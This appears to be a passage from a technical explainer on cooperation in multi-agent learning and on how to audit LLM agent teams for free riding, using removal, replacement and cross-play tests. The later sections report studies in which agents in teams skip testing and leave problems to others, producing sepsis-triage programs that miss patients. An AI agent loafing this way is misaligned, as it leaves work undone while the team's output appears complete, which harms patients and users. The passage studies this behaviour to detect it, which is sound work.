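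One of the games, Escape Room, tests only whether agents will volunteer. With five agents, at least three have to pull a lever at the same time, each taking a penalty of 1, and every agent standing at the door then gets a reward of 10. The best possible total is 17. Agents trained on their own rewards never learned to pull the lever. Agents that valued the others' estimated rewards reached the best total, as did agents that knew the true rewards.

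In Clean Up, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. Five agents that knew and valued one another's true rewards collected 1,530 apples, more than any other group. But some of them lived off the work of others. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. A second group used estimated rewards and a preference against inequality. It collected about 12% fewer apples, but each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

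The preference against inequality worked only with an extra term for the reward each agent could expect soon. Without it, an agent that had just eaten seemed far ahead of one that was cleaning, even though apples were about to grow for the cleaner. When the agents could see only part of the map, the same term misled them and cooperation collapsed. Agents that simply valued the others' rewards kept cooperating.

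Estimating rewards this way works best when all agents value the same things. It still helped when two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the others did, but Mohamed and colleagues didn't test agents with entirely different aims. They also gave every agent in a group the same kind of preference. An agent that always values others' rewards might be as easy to exploit as the cooperators in Trust-and-Split.

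#### Reciprocal Q-augmentation

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, also let an agent judge the other by its own experience, but add a way to retaliate. The agent learns Q(s, a₁, a₂), the reward it can expect in situation s if it does a₁ and the other agent does a₂. It also learns to predict the other agent's response, â₂, to each action it might take. It then forms two values:

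cooperative value = Q(s, a₁, a₂) + α · Q(s, â₂, a₁)

defecting value = Q(s, a₁, a₂) − α · Q(s, â₂, a₁)

The last term estimates what the agent itself would earn in the other's place, and α sets the term's weight. The agent learns one policy from each value.

Agents that used only the cooperative policy did very well with copies of themselves, but an agent trained with PPO on its own reward easily exploited them. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 3 and successful exploitation gives the exploiter 4. The cooperative agent received 0.7 per round against the PPO agent, which received 3.7.

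Morri and colleagues therefore added a rule for switching between cooperation and defection. The agent keeps a running total of how far the other agent's actions fall short of what a cooperative partner would do. The total can't fall below zero, so good behaviour doesn't build up unlimited credit. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a set number of rounds, then resets the total and cooperates again.

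With this rule, the PPO agent learned to cooperate, even when both agents were still learning. The combined rewards, averaged over the end of training, were:

| Game | Best possible | Two PPO agents | PPO and a switching agent, both learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 16.8 |

(In the traveler's dilemma, each agent names a number from 2 to 10 and gains by going slightly below the other, although both would earn most by naming 10.)

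Retaliation worked less well in a small version of Clean Up, where agents can also "zap" each other out of the game for a few rounds. Two PPO agents earned 14 together. A PPO agent earned 18 with a partner that always cooperated and 16 with one that switched, but the results varied too much between runs to be sure of the order. The switching agent tried to zap its partner about twice as often as the purely cooperative one. Zapping an agent stops it from cleaning, so both agents get fewer apples.

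The method has been tested with only two agents, which makes it easy to know whom to punish. It also requires both agents to have the same actions and face a similar game, because otherwise swapping their roles would make no sense. It still worked when the agents' payoffs differed in size but kept the same order.

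## How to test whether a trained team is free riding

A team's score doesn't show which of its agents earned it. Ben-Gal and Tong prove this with a small example. Two agents each write 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is whichever number the team submits. In one system the team always submits agent 1's number, and in the other it always submits agent 2's. Both systems earn 1 half the time, so their rewards have the same distribution. But agent 1 decides the reward in the first system and has no effect on it in the second. No analysis of the rewards alone can tell the two systems apart, however many runs it covers.

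Pairing each reward with what the agents wrote distinguishes the two systems. In the first, the reward always equals agent 1's number, while in the second it averages 0.5 whatever agent 1 wrote. An auditor should therefore log every agent's output along with the result. But the auditor can learn little from logs about an agent that always writes "I agree", because they contain no attempts where it wrote anything else. To measure how much such an agent contributes, the auditor has to change the team and run it again.

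### Start with the untrained team

The auditor should run each test on the team both before and after training, with identical prompts, tools and tasks. If an agent added nothing before training, its role may be pointless. If it added ten percentage points before training and nothing afterwards, training may be the cause. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison when they measured the influence of ReMA's reasoning agent.

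The tests also need enough runs to detect small contributions. If a team succeeds about 80% of the time, detecting a contribution of 3 percentage points by the two-standard-error rule takes about 1,400 runs with the agent and 1,400 without. Using the same tasks in both conditions usually reduces this number.

### Remove one agent, then several

The simplest test is to delete an agent and have the others do the tasks. This measures the agent's difference reward in the finished team. If the score stays the same, the team doesn't need that agent for those tasks, as long as its teammates stay. Sometimes the score rises. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, used removal tests to rank the agents in teams that did office tasks from the WorkBench benchmark. Deleting the agent whose removal had looked most beneficial raised success on new tasks by 3.5 points and cut token use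 by 26.5%.

An auditor should run the team without the suspected agent rather than rely on a language model to predict how it would do. Lu and colleagues tested such predictions on a set of Minecraft crafting tasks and found that they were wrong in 30–52% of cases. Most of the errors were predictions that the smaller team would succeed when it in fact failed. A stronger model didn't reliably do better. These errors make agents look less necessary than they are, so an auditor who relies on the predictions will accuse too many agents of free riding.

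If the team can't run without an agent, such as an orchestrator, removing that agent will reduce the team's score to zero. That result shows only that the team needs an agent in that role, not that the current one does it well.

Removing an agent can also give misleading results when agents are redundant. For example, agents A and B might both look up facts while agent C writes the answer.

| Team | Before training | After training |
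| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B and C | 62% | 80% |
| Without A | 56% | 79% |
| Without B | 56% | 79% |
| Without C | 45% | 55% |
| Without A and B | 38% | 40% |

After training, removing both lookup agents, A and B, lowers the team's score by 40 points, compared with 24 before. Removing either one alone lowers it by only 1 point, compared with 6 before. The two agents together became more valuable, and each became good enough to cover for the other. If both had stopped contributing, the team would have scored close to 80% with both removed. An auditor who only removed agents one at a time would wrongly conclude that training had taught both to free ride.

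In WorkBench, two of the five agents had the same role and tools, and adding the second one brought no further gain. Tests that removed a single agent from the team gave most of the agents almost no credit, although they were useful in smaller teams. The resulting rankings had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.50 with rankings by Shapley value, compared with averages of 0.66 to 0.82 across all benchmarks.

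Removing agents in pairs isn't enough if three agents duplicate one another, because the third can still do the job. A team of ten also has 45 pairs to test. A sensible shortcut is to remove whole groups of agents that share a role or a set of tools.

These tests still can't show how A and B divide the work. The numbers would be the same whether both looked up every fact or B waited while A did it, so the auditor has to read the transcripts. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) automates part of this. A language model traces each scored part of the final answer back to the messages that supported it, and a formula divides the credit among their senders. In a three-agent medical team, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than computing Shapley values by rerunning smaller teams, and the two methods' rankings largely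 agreed (a rank correlation of 0.81). But a trace only shows whose content the team used in one run, and the team might have managed without it.

### Replace the agent

An auditor can also keep the agent's place in the team and change what fills it. One option is a blank message. Another is the agent's untrained version, which means loading the old weights for that role alone if the agents share a model. Comparing the two helps separate an agent that never contributed from one that stopped contributing during training. These team success rates are also invented:

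| Trained agent | Its untrained version | Blank message | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 70% | 60% | The agent contributes, and training improved it |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | The agent contributes as much as it did before training |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | The role adds nothing here, or another agent covers it |
| 80% | 86% | 80% | The agent stopped contributing during training |

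The last row of the table is the strongest sign of free riding. The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the teammates trained alongside the new version and may handle the old version's messages badly even if those messages are just as good.

Replacing a message with a blank one causes a similar problem. Chen and colleagues prove that when later agents read a message word for word, blanking it changes what they read by an amount that depends on how often the agent would have written something else. This creates a bias that more runs don't remove. The bias shifts the estimated value of every message at the same point in the workflow equally, so it doesn't affect which of them looks best. But the shift differs between points, so comparing a planner with a tester by blanking each one's message could rank them wrongly.

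Chen and colleagues also measure influence with C3's re-runs, which compare an agent's real messages with one another instead of with a blank. If the final answers don't depend on which message the later agents read, those agents are probably ignoring it. Comparing answers is better than comparing scores, because a message can change one wrong answer into another. But an agent that writes the same excellent plan every time also shows no influence on this test, so the auditor still needs the comparison with a blank.

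### Pair the agent with new partners

An agent may look useful only because its teammates have learned to work around it. To check this, the developer can train the same team several times from different random seeds and then mix agents from different runs, which researchers call cross-play. Suppose three runs each produce a planner and a coder. If every coder does worse with planner 1 than with the other planners, planner 1 is probably weak. If each planner works well only with the coder it trained with, the pairs have probably developed private conventions.

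A poor result with new partners doesn't show that an agent is free riding. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that leading language models struggle to coordinate with independently developed partners even in very simple environments. They attribute this largely to the models' limited understanding of the coordination problem and weak reasoning about what their partners believe.

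An agent that scores poorly with an unfamiliar partner may be free riding, or it may not know the partner's conventions. Written conventions can help distinguish the two. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote programs to play cooperative games and improved them by playing with copies of themselves. In the card game Hanabi, agents that were given human players' conventions did better with an unfamiliar partner than earlier methods did. An auditor could give both agents a short description of how the team exchanges work and repeat the test. If the score recovers, the agent was probably willing to do the work but didn't know its partner's conventions.

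If each agent has its own reward, the new partners should include a greedy one. In the previous section, only a greedy partner revealed how easy the agents trained on summed rewards were to exploit.

### Compare the team with independent agents

None of these tests shows whether the team is worth having. A team of four might beat a single agent only because it generates four times as much text. He and colleagues correct for this with an "equal-budget ladder". They divide the number of tokens the team used by the average number one agent uses alone, which gives the number of independent agents, n, that the same tokens would pay for. The team can then reach three levels:

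1. It beats a single agent.
2. It beats a majority vote among n independent agents.
3. It beats their "pass@n", the chance that at least one of the n agents is right.

If agents answer independently and each is right with probability p on a given question, pass@n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. No method of choosing among the n answers can do better than pass@n, because it can't pick a right answer that no agent gave. A team that reaches the third level must therefore have found some answers by exchanging information.

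He and colleagues tested teams of four on HiddenBench, where each agent holds only some of the facts needed for a decision, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that every agent can read in full:

| Task and method | Team accuracy | Independent agents for the same tokens | Their pass@n | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiddenBench, shared message board | 36.9% | 8.6 | 70.0% | 2 |
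| HiddenBench, two-round debate | 68.8% | 8.8 | 70.3% | 2 |
| HiddenBench, agents forward their facts | 95.9% | 6.2 | 64.9% | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond, shared message board | 90.9% | 4.2 | 94.8% | 0 |

The GPQA-Diamond team didn't reliably beat a single agent. This isn't evidence of free riding, because agents that all see the same question have little new information to share. The ladder also can't identify an idle member. A silent agent uses few tokens, so it hardly changes the number of independent agents the team has to beat. Three good agents can therefore reach the third level while a fourth does nothing.

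An auditor should compare a trained team with both untrained and trained agents working alone. In one experiment by He and colleagues, training left individual agents about as accurate as before, but their group gained 17.7 points on tasks that the agents could solve alone both before and after training. Comparing the group only with untrained agents wouldn't have shown that this gain came from working together.

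### False alarms

A backup agent contributes little on average because it acts only when another agent fails. If the main agent fails on 5% of tasks and the backup completes four out of five of those, removing the backup lowers the team's success rate by 4 percentage points. The auditor can test the backup by blanking the main agent's output and checking whether the backup takes over.

A specialist's contribution is also hard to detect if few tasks require it. Suppose a security reviewer matters on only 2% of tasks but raises the success rate on those from 10% to 90%. Averaged over all tasks, it adds 1.6 percentage points. If the team succeeds about 80% of the time, detecting that difference would take about 5,000 runs with the reviewer and 5,000 without. A few dozen tasks chosen because they involve security would be enough.

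The result of the test also depends on which score is used. Lu and colleagues changed the language model behind each role in a medical team. Changing the safety reviewer's model lowered diagnostic accuracy by only 1 point but the ethical reasoning score by 8. An auditor who looked only at diagnoses might have mistaken the reviewer for a free rider.

An auditor who measures free riding by counting activity can mistake an efficient team for one with free riders. In another experiment by He and colleagues, each of four identical agents could read one message or give that right to a teammate. In about a third of runs, one agent collected enough of these rights to read every fact. Allowing transfers raised accuracy from 49.6% to 67.7%. The other agents read less, but the team still depended on the facts they supplied.

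Finally, agents can all work hard and still add little because they make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates the correlation between agents' answers in debates at 0.56 to 0.85. By the standard formula for correlated samples, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation, ten such agents are equivalent to 1.2 to 1.7 independent ones. The paper compares this loss to the decline in individual productivity in human groups but explicitly does not claim that the agents are loafing. Using different models or giving the agents different information would probably help such a team more than changing the credit scheme.

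### When the credit scheme isn't the cause

Agents can also leave work undone without any team training. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares single Claude models with teams of one manager and eight coders on the same programming tasks. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient, which was impossible on the data provided. The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases than the single models' programs. The gap was 59 points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

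Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. On average across the models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams' programs. Accounting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so the behaviours statistically explain about 84% of it.

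This evidence has some weaknesses. The language model that labelled the behaviours had been shown how each run turned out, although it had to quote evidence from the transcripts. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models, all of which were from Anthropic. But Srinivasan and colleagues also changed the teams directly. When the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, the sepsis programs caught 26 points more cases than the ordinary teams' programs did. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help.

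*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) studies a related tendency, which it calls "cognitive loafing", without having agents exchange messages. It too suggests that the social setting alone can reduce how much independent work a model does.

Removing agents one at a time could miss free riding on shared jobs, such as testing. For example, each coder may have written a module that the program can't run without, so every agent looks essential even though nobody tested the result. An auditor should list the jobs that belong to no single agent and count how often any agent does them. If the untrained team skips these jobs as often as the trained one, training didn't create the problem. In that case, it's worth trying to assign each job to a particular agent before changing the reward.

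If the problem appeared during training, the auditor still has to check whether the updates reinforced it. The training logs should contain the average signal for idle turns and for working turns in similar situations. If idle turns average +0.02 and working turns −0.01, training favours idling, and a penalty for using tokens is one possible reason. To find out whether the credit scheme is the cause, the developer has to train a second team from the same starting point, changing only the signal, and ideally run each version several times.
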